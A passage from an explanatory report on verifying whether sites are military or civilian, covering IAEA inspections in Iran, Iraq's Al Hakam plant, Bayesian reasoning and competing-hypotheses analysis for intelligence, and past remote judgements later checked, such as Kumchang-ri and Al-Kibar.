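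They can't do that for the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Iran later said the plant had also been attacked. The Agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, and in November it said it was "increasingly concerned", according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is inside the Isfahan tunnels. If so, the traffic at the entrance could have been related to the plant, the stored uranium, both or neither.

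The IAEA knows where the Pickaxe Mountain site near Natanz is, but not what it is for. In September Rafael Grossi, the Agency's director general, reported movement around the complex in satellite images but said inspectors did not know what was happening inside (ynet Global, *IAEA detects new activity at Iran’s fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site*, 2026). In October he said he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged nuclear sites (Asharq Al-Awsat, *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*, 2026). That is useful evidence about those sites, but it doesn't rule out work elsewhere. The Agency has had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so it can't say how many centrifuges Iran has, and a few halls of them would be hard to find from above.

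In November the Agency wrote that it "is not able to conclude" that all declared material has remained in peaceful activities, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). The news site Tabnak adds a comment of its own, that this does not prove diversion. The comment is correct, because the Agency can no longer show either that material was diverted or that it wasn't.

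Iran's refusal to admit inspectors doesn't establish whether its nuclear work is military. A state that had moved its uranium for a weapon would keep inspectors out, but so might one that feared a visit would help an enemy choose targets. Iran told the IAEA that discussions could not resume while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling". The IAEA offered to take Iran's security concerns into account but would not accept them as grounds for suspending its agreement with Iran.

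Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% is stronger evidence. Some research reactors elsewhere run on highly enriched fuel, so the Times of Israel goes too far in stating that uranium enriched to this level has no peaceful purpose. But Iran's main research reactor, in Tehran, uses 20% uranium, and no reactor that Iran has declared needs hundreds of kilograms at 60%, so civilian need doesn't explain the stock. The size of the stock is consistent with Iran wanting a weapon, the option of one later, or something to bargain with. A memorandum that Donald Trump and Iran's president signed in June 2026 envisaged diluting the uranium in Iran under IAEA supervision. Three weeks later, Trump declared the memorandum over.

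### The building at Parchin

Parchin is a military complex south-east of Tehran where Iran makes and tests explosives. In November 2011 the IAEA reported information from member states that Iran had put a large steel chamber in a building there to contain explosive tests relevant to nuclear weapons. Inspectors had visited Parchin twice in 2005, but not that building. Early in 2012 they asked to see it, and Iran refused. Satellite images couldn't show whether the building held a chamber, but from February 2012 they showed extensive work on and around the building.

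The IAEA gained access to the building in September 2015, as part of the settlement that accompanied that year's nuclear deal. Iranian technicians took samples inside while the Agency monitored them remotely. Yukiya Amano, then the Agency's director general, went in with a senior colleague and found recent renovation work but no equipment.

The samples contained two particles of what appeared to be processed natural uranium. In its final assessment that December, the IAEA judged that these were too few to show a connection with the use of nuclear material. Iran maintained that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but the IAEA wrote that neither the samples nor the images supported this. It added that the work since 2012 had seriously undermined its ability to verify anything at the site.

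Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer and former senior IAEA inspector, had doubted the case from the start. Writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in 2013, he argued that such a chamber would have been poorly suited to the tests in question and that the allegation rested on intelligence that outsiders couldn't examine. He also argued that uranium is very hard to remove from a building, so sampling should still reveal any tests that had used it.

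The result gives Kelley some support, since two particles are very little for a building that had supposedly contained explosions involving uranium. But his argument about traces applies only to tests with uranium. A test of the explosives alone would have left no uranium, so the samples are weaker evidence of whether one took place, and any explosives would have been gone for years by 2015. The IAEA's refusal to endorse either account therefore seems right.

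The IAEA got into the building at Parchin too late and under too many constraints to show what it had been for. Iran had declared no nuclear material there, so inspectors also had no stock to weigh and no production records to compare with it. Governments wanted the nuclear deal to go ahead, so the IAEA's board closed its consideration of the issue on 15 December 2015 with the building's purpose unresolved.

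The Agency was firmer in its wider assessment, which drew on documents, interviews and procurement records from many places. It concluded that Iran had coordinated work relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued afterwards but had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring certain skills.

### When purpose is the legal test

Telling civilian from military use is harder for chemical and biological inspectors, because the same substance can be lawful or unlawful depending on what its owner intends to do with it.

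The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, likewise defines a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this test the general-purpose criterion. A list of banned substances would have missed new agents and outlawed chemicals that industry needs. For example, a cylinder of chlorine that could purify drinking water becomes a chemical weapon when an army acquires it to gas people.

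The rules also allow some military work and forbid some civilian work. An army may keep small amounts of a nerve agent to test gas masks, and it may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, so showing that a laboratory belongs to a defence ministry doesn't show a breach. A civilian company that made either agent for a weapon would be breaking the rules, however it was registered.

Inspectors can't observe a purpose, but they can check quantities, which is why it is so useful that the chemical and biological weapons conventions both refer to quantities. If a state declares that a chemical is for pesticide, the declaration implies certain amounts of raw material and product, and some customers. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects declared plants and can compare such figures with what it finds. The biological convention has no inspectorate and requires no such accounts.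 Bacteria also multiply, so a small sample can become a large stock, and weighing the stock on the day of a visit would reveal little. Inspectors would learn more by checking the capacity to grow bacteria and the nutrients bought to feed them.

### Growth media in Iraq

Iraq began building the Al Hakam plant in the desert south-west of Baghdad in 1988. After the 1991 Gulf War, it declared the plant to the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council had set up to oversee Iraq's disarmament. Iraq said that Al Hakam made protein for animal feed from single-celled organisms. Making this protein requires fermenters, the tanks in which microbes grow, as does producing anthrax for a weapon. UNSCOM's inspectors first visited in 1991, and some of them thought the remote site and widely spaced buildings were strange for a feed factory. They used their wide rights of access for more than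 three years but could not prove that it was anything else.

Purchase records changed the argument. UNSCOM learned from foreign suppliers that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth media, the nutrient mixtures used to grow bacteria. Iraq said its hospitals needed the media for diagnostic tests. But the hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the shipment would have lasted them nearly two centuries, and media spoil within a few years. The media had also come in large drums, although hospital laboratories use small amounts at a time. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes and attributed losses to rioting after the war.

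The discrepancy concerned hospitals, and nobody had found the missing growth media at Al Hakam. The inspectors also had to infer that anyone using growth media on this scale must have large fermenters, and that Al Hakam was one of the few suitable sites in Iraq. This is weaker evidence than finding the wrong material in a plant's tanks, but it was enough for UNSCOM to tell the Security Council in April 1995 that Iraq had probably used the media to make biological weapons agents.

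On 1 July 1995, after the purchase records had made its denial of production untenable, Iraq admitted making anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk at Al Hakam. It continued to deny putting them into weapons until August, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Within days Iraq also admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

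Iraq had stopped producing agent there by the time inspectors arrived. What they saw in 1991 may have been consistent with a plant trying to make animal feed, so even a perfect inspection of its current use could have missed the earlier agent production. The import records went back to 1988, when Iraq was preparing to produce the agents.

### Russian visitors in Indiana

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly inside institutes that also did real civilian research. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of these institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. British and American experts visited four institutes in January 1991 and left convinced that he was right, but their hosts insisted that the work was defensive. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, acknowledged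 that the programme had existed. That September, Britain, Russia and the United States agreed to let one another's experts visit non-military biological sites.

The visits were reciprocal, so Russian experts could choose sites in the West. Early in 1994 they visited a Pfizer plant near Terre Haute, Indiana. The US Army had built it during the Second World War to fill bombs with anthrax, but the war ended before production began. Pfizer later took it over and made antibiotics there. The Russian visitors disputed that its purpose was purely commercial.

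The Russians had some grounds for suspicion. The Army had designed the plant for biological weapons, and it had large-scale fermenters. An American team would have been suspicious of a similar plant in Russia, and American and British visitors did argue that several Russian plants had more capacity than their civilian work could explain. But the Army's plans for the plant were half a century old, and making antibiotics requires fermenters. Nothing public suggests that Pfizer was making weapons. The Russian government also had a motive to find a Western counterpart to its own programme, which would have made the two sides look equally guilty.

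Neither side disputed that the fermenters existed, so another walk round the plant would not have settled the question. Records of what went into them, what came out and who bought it might have helped, as similar records did in Iraq. A company could object that such records contain trade secrets, and a determined sceptic could still argue that the plant was being held in reserve. That argument is hard to rebut because spare capacity produces nothing that an inspector can trace to a customer.

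UNSCOM could keep demanding explanations because the Security Council backed it and sanctions gave Iraq a reason to answer. The three governments had no neutral body to judge their findings, and the visits lapsed in the mid-1990s before Western experts had seen Russia's military biological laboratories. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention then spent years negotiating a protocol with declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing in part that it would expose company secrets without catching violators.

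## How analysts weigh ambiguous evidence

The Russian visitors to Terre Haute and their American hosts agreed that the plant had large fermenters, but not on how much this proved. Bayes' rule, a theorem about probability, lets people put such a disagreement into numbers and see exactly which judgement they disagree about, though it can't settle who is right. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick describes tests of the rule that the CIA sponsored while he was an analyst there.

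### The odds calculation

The rule is simplest when analysts work with odds. If one site in five is military, the odds that a given site is military are 1 to 4. New evidence changes the odds like this:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of one explanation against another before the analyst considers the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the other is true. In Zlotnick's example, an analyst thinks troops are twice as likely to deploy to a border if war is imminent as if it isn't, so the ratio is 2. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, which become the prior odds for the next piece of evidence.

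Suppose a country has 2,000 industrial sites and two of them are covert weapons plants, a base rate of one in 1,000. Suppose 90% of covert plants give off an unusual pattern of heat, and so do 5% of ordinary sites. The prior odds that a site is covert are 2 to 1,998, and the likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 5, or 18. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 36 to 1,998, so a site with this heat pattern has about a 1.8% chance of being covert.

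A site that shows the heat signature has only about a 2% chance of being a covert plant, far below the 90% that many people would guess. About 5% of the 1,998 ordinary sites, or 100 sites, show the same heat, and they outnumber the one or two covert plants that do. The signature is still useful because it cuts the search from 2,000 sites to about 102, but it isn't grounds for accusing anyone.

When covert plants are this rare, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching every plant. The probability that a site with the signature is a covert plant would rise only to about 2% if all covert plants had the signature, but to about 15% if only 0.5% of ordinary sites had it. The same arithmetic applies to software that searches satellite images for data centres.

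### Signatures that repeat each other

Suppose the flagged site has a second signature, as strong as the heat pattern and independent of it. Independent means that covert plants with the heat pattern are as likely to have the new signature as covert plants without it, and that the same is true of ordinary sites. The analyst multiplies the odds by 18 again, which raises the probability to about 24%. A third signature of this kind would raise it to about 85%.

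The calculation goes badly wrong if the new signature only repeats the old one. For example, a thermal image may show a warm roof, and an optical image may show that the snow on it has melted. If every warm roof melts its snow, an analyst who knows about the heat can already be certain that the snow has melted, whether the site is covert or ordinary. The melted snow therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 1.8%. An analyst who multiplied the odds by 18 anyway would count the same heat twice and report 24%.

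Most real cases are somewhere in between, and the dependence can be hard to notice. In a guide to nuclear imagery, Krawec tells analysts to establish the context before collecting images. This is sensible because the context supplies the prior, but it also makes double-counting easy. For example, Pabian's reading of the building near Anarak relied mainly on a news report, so citing that reading as separate confirmation would count the report again.

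### Weak evidence about end use

The same rule applies to end use. Suppose 80% of military sites in some category have a guarded fence, and so do 70% of civilian ones. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 70, or about 1.14. An analyst who started with even odds would, after seeing a guarded fence, raise the probability of military use only to about 53%. This is why fences, remoteness and burial are such weak evidence on their own.

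Adding more such features doesn't help much. Three independent features of this strength would raise a 50% prior to only 60%, and these features aren't independent, because an owner who fears an attack may want all of them. Zlotnick describes a similar problem in predicting an invasion. If earlier threats have already convinced the analyst that the larger country is at least applying heavy pressure, troop movements towards the border are weak evidence of a coming attack, because they are almost as likely without an invasion as with one. Similarly, once an analyst knows that a site's owner wants strong protection, another guard post is weak evidence that the work inside is military.

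Evidence about policy also loses value over time. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders gave public assurances that their military aid to Cuba was only defensive. Zlotnick points out that even an analyst who trusted them shouldn't have treated this as a permanent commitment, because governments change their minds. A state's declaration about what a plant is for deserves the same caution, because it may have been true when it was made but no longer be true.

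### When nothing shows up

If a signature makes a covert plant more likely, its absence must make a covert plant less likely. In the invented country, 10% of covert plants and 95% of ordinary sites lack the unusual heat, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of about 0.1. If other evidence had put a site at even odds, a clear thermal image with no unusual heat would reduce the probability of a covert plant to about 10%.

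A missing signature is evidence against an activity only if the analyst had a good chance of seeing it. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, tells analysts to ask why expected evidence is missing. The event may not have happened, it may not normally be observable, someone may be concealing it, or nobody may have looked. A centrifuge plant releases almost nothing into the air, so the lack of a visible plume is not evidence against a centrifuge plant. The lack of a heat pattern is not evidence either if clouds covered the site on every pass.

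The absence of heat is weaker evidence against a covert plant when the owner is secretive, but it should still make the analyst slightly less suspicious. If concealment meant that only 30% of covert plants showed the heat, its absence would lower a 50% probability of a covert plant to about 42%, instead of 10%.

Heuer warns against rejecting deception too early. Analysts shouldn't expect to find evidence of a well-planned deception easily, so he would keep the possibility open at least until a systematic search has found nothing. This is good advice for an analyst who never considered deception, but without a limit it can let analysts fit any finding to their suspicion. They could take guards as a sign that a site is secret, and a lack of guards as a sign that a clever owner has made it look ordinary.

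Seeing guards at a site and not seeing them can't both be evidence of a covert plant, so an analyst whose suspicion grows in either case isn't basing it on the images. Whether the site is covert or ordinary, the chance of seeing guards and the chance of not seeing them add up to 100%. If guards are more likely at a covert plant than at an ordinary site, their absence must be less likely there. An analyst can reasonably think that covert programmes use guards about as often as ordinary sites do, but then the presence or absence of guards doesn't help distinguish the two.

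People tend to judge evidence by the conclusion they already hold. The best protection is to write down, before the satellite passes or the inspectors arrive, which results would lower the probability of military use and roughly by how much. Zlotnick gives an example in which this bias led to too little suspicion. Analysts who thought the Soviet Union would never be foolish enough to ship missiles to Cuba found it hard to believe refugees who said they had seen some.

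### The analysis of competing hypotheses

Few intelligence analysts do these calculations. Many learn the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Heuer set out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He thought analysts tend to pick the explanation they suspect is right and then look for support, without noticing that most of what they find also fits other explanations. In ACH, analysts compare the explanations side by side, in eight steps.

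Suppose analysts find a large, plain hall inside a guarded fence. They first list every reasonable explanation, in this case a covert centrifuge plant, a textile mill and an army depot. They preferably do this as a group, since people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities. Next they list the evidence and arguments, including their own assumptions and anything they would expect to see but haven't. Then they put the evidence in a table and work across each row, judging how well that item fits each explanation.

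| Evidence | Centrifuge plant | Textile mill | Army depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded fence | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Rows of cooling units | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Weekly deliveries of cotton | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |

In the fourth step, analysts reconsider the explanations and delete evidence that doesn't help to separate them, such as the fence here. In the fifth, they work down the columns and try to reject explanations. They rank the explanation with the fewest inconsistencies as the most likely, which here is the mill, with none, followed by the centrifuge plant with one and the depot with two. They then ask how the answer would change if a crucial item, such as the cotton, were wrong or misleading. In the seventh step, they report how likely all the explanations are, not just the favourite. Finally, they list future observations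 that would suggest the analysis was mistaken.

Without the photographs of cotton, the centrifuge plant and the mill would get the same score, although mills are vastly more common. No step in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) requires analysts to use a base rate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) point out that ACH will depart from Bayes' rule when the prior probabilities are far from equal, as they are when one of the explanations is a covert plant.

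Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, also object to counting only the inconsistencies. Suppose four items of evidence strongly support one explanation and a fifth strongly conflicts with it. The same four items barely bear on a second explanation, and the fifth mildly conflicts with it. ACH ranks the second explanation higher because it ignores the support for the first. Heuer called the count only a rough ranking that analysts should adjust, but he also told them that supporting evidence was far less significant than conflicting evidence.

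### Does the method reduce bias?

Mandel and his colleagues tested ACH by giving 50 British intelligence analysts a problem with a calculable answer. The analysts had to estimate how likely a detained man was to belong to each of four invented tribes. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 traits were in each tribe, and which of the traits the man had. Half had just taken ACH training and used the method, while the others worked however they liked.

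The group using Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) gave probabilities that were wrong by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that ACH helped. Random guesses would have been wrong by 33 points. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their total averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other. ACH users were much better at judging which traits were informative, but this didn't make their final answers more accurate.

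There is little evidence on whether analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Mandel and colleagues cite an experiment with only 24 participants, in which ACH reduced the bias among non-analysts but had no effect on analysts. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) cites a later experiment that found no reduction.

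Their own experiment used evidence that looked more like real intelligence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether each of several suspects was a gang member or a street artist, based on vague criminal records and informants of varying reliability. ACH users did no better than people without a method on any test of consistency. Reports that should have counted for nothing still moved their ratings about 30% as much as completely reliable reports did. Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment in which ACH users treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent, the same error as with the warm roof and the melted snow.

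Agencies adopted the method without much of this evidence. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* found that American agencies strongly promoted such techniques but made little effort to assess them. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), published in the CIA's journal, criticizes Heuer for blaming failures on psychological bias and neglecting errors of logic.

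The experiments test only part of what ACH is for. The participants received their explanations and evidence ready-made and worked alone, so the studies provide little evidence on whether a group using ACH would think of an explanation that everyone had missed. That could matter a lot with an unfamiliar building. The table also leaves a record that a colleague can check. The scoring has the least support, and analysts could replace the count of inconsistencies with likelihood ratios and a base rate while keeping the table.

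Combining several people's estimates may help more. Mandel and his colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, which cut the average error by 35%. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%. Much of the gain from averaging was mechanical, since averaging random answers reduced their error by a similar amount. But larger groups of analysts also ranked the tribes more accurately, while averaging more random answers did not improve the ranking.

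### Probability and confidence

Intelligence reports usually give probabilities in words. American intelligence standards define "likely" as 55 to 80% and "very likely" as 80 to 95%. Reports may also rate confidence in a judgement as low, moderate or high, based on how many independent sources support it, how reliable they are and how much the judgement depends on assumptions.

Confidence in a probability depends on how easily new information could change it. Someone about to toss an ordinary coin can be highly confident that the probability of heads is 50%, because another look at the coin would not change the estimate. An analyst who knows nothing about a sealed building except that two colleagues disagree about it might also say 50%, but with low confidence, because one good photograph could move the estimate to 5% or 95%.

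The 24% for a site with two independent signatures could likewise deserve high or low confidence. It would deserve high confidence if researchers had measured how common the signatures were at hundreds of sites that someone later inspected. If an analyst had guessed the rates, correct arithmetic would still give 24%, but the figure would deserve little confidence.

Readers often mistake high confidence for high probability, so the American standards bar analysts from stating both in the same sentence. But if analysts leave out the confidence level altogether, readers can't tell how well supported a judgement is. The Pentagon used the word "likely" in its judgement about China's missile silos, for instance, and readers can't tell from that word how many separate sources the judgement rests on.

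### Where the prior comes from

The most common objection to using Bayes' rule here is that nobody knows the base rate of covert programmes. They are rare and secret, so any prior is a guess, and an exact-looking result can hide that. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, an account of three CIA projects that used the rule, records reservations about where the method applies and describes the results of the most complex project, on the Middle East, as less satisfying than the others.

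Zlotnick concedes that there is "no escaping" some starting estimate. An analyst who calls a site suspicious without giving a starting estimate has still assumed one. Zlotnick defends putting numbers on such judgements on the grounds that analysts disagree whatever method they use, and that the disagreement is just as serious when they leave it unstated.

A more practical reply is to show the result for a range of priors. This table uses the signatures from the invented country.

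| Prior probability of a covert plant | After one signature | After two independent signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 24% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 77% |

After one signature, the site is probably civilian whichever prior is right, so people who disagree about the prior can still agree not to accuse anyone. After two, the probability of military use ranges from 3% to 77% depending on the prior, and more images of the same two signatures won't settle the disagreement. The analysts would do better to look for an independent signature or to debate which sites make a fair comparison. A factory in a country that has hidden such plants before should be given a higher prior than a similar factory elsewhere.

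Showing a range still involves guesswork, because someone has to choose its endpoints. The likelihood ratios can be just as uncertain, because analysts learn what covert plants look like from the ones that have been found, and those were probably easier to spot than the rest. The true share of covert plants with a given signature may therefore be lower than the known cases suggest, and an analyst who relies on those cases will be too reassured when the signature is absent.

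## Judgements from afar that were later checked

Occasionally a judgement that analysts made from a distance can be checked, because a government lets visitors in, an army occupies the country, a regime falls, or the owner publishes photographs. Analysts usually infer a site's function from something they can see, then infer its end use, and the early steps can be right even when a later one is wrong.

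### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon. Four years later, American intelligence was watching a very large excavation in a mountainside at Kumchang-ri (also spelled Kumchang-ni). The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that about 15,000 people were thought to be working there. Analysts believed that North Korea was building a reactor or a reprocessing plant, either of which would have broken the agreement.

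South Korean reports added more detail. *Kumchangni*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists, mentions high-voltage wire around an artificial lake and a large military force in an isolated area. The cavern was big enough for a 200-megawatt reactor. Kim Deog-ryong, a South Korean opposition politician, said the elite engineers, the wiring and a dam proved the site was nuclear. But an underground arms factory or command post would also need engineers, electricity, water and guards.

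Officials differed in how confident they were. In August 1998, the Los Angeles Times reported that national security officials had reached no conclusions. But Charles Kartman, an American envoy who had just failed to settle the matter in North Korea, spoke of "compelling evidence" that the site was intended for nuclear-related activities, according to CBS News' *The Last Front Of The Cold War*.

In March 1999 North Korea agreed to a visit, and 14 Americans arrived that May. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reprints the State Department's report. The team spent two days measuring and videotaping the tunnels. Almost all were still bare rock, and the team found no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The U.S. government concluded that the site contained no reactor or reprocessing plant, finished or unfinished. Its size and layout were unsuitable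 for a plutonium-production reactor and poorly suited to reprocessing. A second team found the tunnels empty and unchanged a year later, according to the U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

North Korea could have removed equipment in the nine months between the first press reports and the visit, but it could not easily have changed the dimensions of the cavern, on which the American verdict largely relied. The United States also limited its verdict, concluding that the site did not violate the agreement "at present" but that North Korea could still convert it with substantial modifications.

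The analysts correctly identified the digging but misjudged its function. They knew that the site was large, guarded and secret, but so were many other underground sites in North Korea. Nobody has publicly established what the tunnels were for. *North Korean Probable High Explosive Test Sites* (Albright and Faragasso, 2026) uses the name Kumchang-ni for an outdoor site where North Korea reportedly tests explosives for nuclear weapons, but the shared name doesn't show that it is the same place. Even if the two were connected, the Americans would still have been wrong about a reactor or reprocessing plant.

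### A cotton mill at Al-Hasakah

In November 2011 the Associated Press reported that IAEA investigators suspected Syria might have built an industrial complex at Al-Hasakah, in the north-east of the country, for centrifuges. In satellite images, its layout closely resembled plans for an enrichment plant that Libya had obtained from the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold centrifuge technology abroad. Investigators also had evidence of contact between Khan and a Syrian official. However, the complex appeared to be a cotton-spinning plant by then, and they had found no sign of nuclear work there.

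A German journalist, Paul-Anton Krüger, found and interviewed the chief engineer who had built the plant. Other researchers collected photographs from social media, and Tamara Patton, a nonproliferation researcher, made a three-dimensional model. Pabian concludes that all the available evidence pointed to a cotton-spinning plant, though he thinks the original suspicion justified further enquiry. Writing in 2015, he mentions an inspection only as a future possibility, so the evidence is less direct than at Kumchang-ri. But the engineer could explain what the building had been designed for, which new images could not have shown.

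The mistake was to treat a match with one suspicious plan as strong evidence without asking how many ordinary factories would also match it. A spinning mill needs a large hall with steady temperature and humidity, as well as workshops and stores. The Khan contacts were a good reason for investigators to look at Syria, but they were not evidence about this building.

Pabian gives another example of a misleading shape. An archive image from 2009 shows a deep circular foundation near Shiraz, where Iran had told the IAEA it would build a small research reactor. The foundation looked much like an early stage of Iran's reactor at Arak, but it was for a 30-storey hotel. Photographs people had posted online would have quickly cleared up the confusion.

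People who knew the site also helped to resolve a 2015 claim by an Iranian dissident group that there was an underground enrichment plant in north-east Tehran. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms-control researcher, found a GPS track left by a European technician who had visited the building, and emailed him. Lewis made a strong case that the site processed security badges. A blogger showed that the group's photograph of the supposed plant came from a company brochure, where it illustrated a room above ground.

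### Tanker trucks in Iraq

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had probably stockpiled at least 100 tons of chemical weapons agents, and possibly 500, with much of it added in the previous year. They also stated without qualification that Iraq had resumed production, though a year earlier they had said only that it could. This firmer judgement relied mainly on pictures of trucks.

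From March 2002, satellite images showed vehicles moving material to and from Iraqi ammunition depots. Some were distinctive tankers called Samarra-type trucks, which Iraq had regularly used with chemical weapons shipments in the late 1980s and during the 1991 Gulf War. At about 11 sites, analysts saw these tankers or other features they associated with chemical weapons, including unusual security and, in at least one place, freshly levelled soil.

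They took the tankers as a sign that Iraq was moving chemical weapons. From the number of movements, they inferred that Iraq had already distributed the weapons to its forces, and from that they concluded that it must have restarted production.

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group investigated all 11 sites and inspected in depth the two that had seemed most suspicious. It found no chemical munitions at either. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991, and the group found no credible sign that production had resumed. American image analysts then re-examined their pictures of one of the two sites, the Al Musayyib barracks, using the inspection results and the accounts of its former commanders. This time they concluded that the pictures showed conventional maintenance and logistics.

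President George W. Bush appointed a commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb to examine the intelligence failure. In 2005 it concluded that analysts had relied far too heavily on the tankers and should have considered more ordinary explanations, such as carrying water or fighting fires. The commission accepted that the trucks had once been associated with chemical weapons. But an army can use the same tankers for other things, so the analysts also needed to know how often the tankers appeared at depots with no chemical weapons.

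The commission also questioned whether truck movements had increased at all. In 2001 and 2002 the United States more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites. A major expansion began in March 2002, the same month analysts began to notice the new activity. Not all of them knew about the expansion. Satellites had not regularly photographed Al Musayyib before then, so nobody knew how many tankers were normal there.

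Suppose a tanker stands at a depot one day in ten. Analysts will see it about once in satellite images from 10 random days and about four times in images from 40, even though the tanker comes no more often. Dividing the sightings by the number of images corrects for this, but analysts have an earlier rate for comparison only if satellites regularly covered the site before. The commission said only that extra images might explain at least part of the increase.

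Other intelligence could have corrected the error, but most of it was poor. The agencies rated none of their human sources on renewed production as highly reliable. One source said that a castor-oil factory could make the nerve agent sarin. The analysts knew that castor beans can yield the poison ricin but not sarin. They should have trusted the source less, but they decided that the factory could probably make both. Reports that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories also made some analysts more confident about chemical weapons, but those reports came from a defector whose story turned out to be false.

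The commission thought it reasonable to believe that Iraq had kept some ability to make chemical weapons, given its past stockpile and its secrecy. The analysts went wrong by moving from that suspicion to a specific claim about stocks and production through a series of steps, without carrying forward the uncertainty of each. If each of three steps is 80% likely to be right, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all three are right is only about 51%. Here every step depended on the tankers carrying or supporting chemical weapons.

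### The factory at Al-Shifa

On 20 August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. American officials said a soil sample collected nearby contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. They also said the factory had links to Osama bin Laden, whose organisation had bombed two American embassies earlier that month.

The factory made medicines, though some officials had initially denied it. Its owner and the Sudanese government said it had never made anything for weapons, and a chemist working for the owner found no trace of EMPTA in samples from the ruins. Those samples don't refute the American result, because they were taken at different spots and times from the American one. But the United States never released its sample for independent testing and opposed a United Nations investigation. Making medicines did not rule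 out weapons work at the same site, but a single sample from outside the building was weak evidence of it. The dispute has never been resolved.

### The reactor at Al-Kibar

Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near Al-Kibar, in eastern Syria, in September 2007. The following April, American officials said publicly that it had been a nuclear reactor. The U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) places it in the desert, on the east side of the Euphrates. The officials had satellite images and also showed photographs taken inside the building during construction, which revealed parts of a reactor that could not be seen from outside.

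The officials were highly confident that North Korea had helped Syria and that the reactor was meant to produce plutonium, but they had only low confidence that the plutonium was for weapons. One reason for their low confidence was that the site had no reprocessing plant, according to 6abc, a Philadelphia television station.

The officials had less trouble ruling out electricity generation as the reactor's purpose. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* reports that the design was similar to North Korea's small plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon, and that there were no power lines or switching equipment. The missing lines were useful but not conclusive evidence, since builders might add them late in construction. The officials gave fewer reasons for ruling out research, saying mainly that Syria already had known facilities better suited to it.

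The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) says there was "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. This can be compatible with the intelligence officials' low-confidence judgement on weapons, because low confidence does not mean low probability. A secret reactor designed to make plutonium has few plausible uses other than weapons, but the officials had not found the plants that would turn its plutonium into a bomb. Those plants could have been elsewhere, Syria might not have built them yet, or it might have expected North Korea to provide the missing step.

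Syria denied that the building was a reactor and cleared the ruins. IAEA inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and their samples contained particles of processed natural uranium. Syria said the uranium had come from Israeli munitions, which the IAEA thought unlikely. Syria then refused further access. Pabian quotes the IAEA's conclusion, from May 2011, that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared.

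Archive images helped date construction, since the most recent image in which a site is still empty gives the earliest date when building could have begun. Pabian reports that the only public way to date the start of construction at Al-Kibar, to about late July 2001, was with free images whose pixels were 80 to 250 metres wide. Images that coarse could show that something new had appeared in the desert, but not that it was a reactor.

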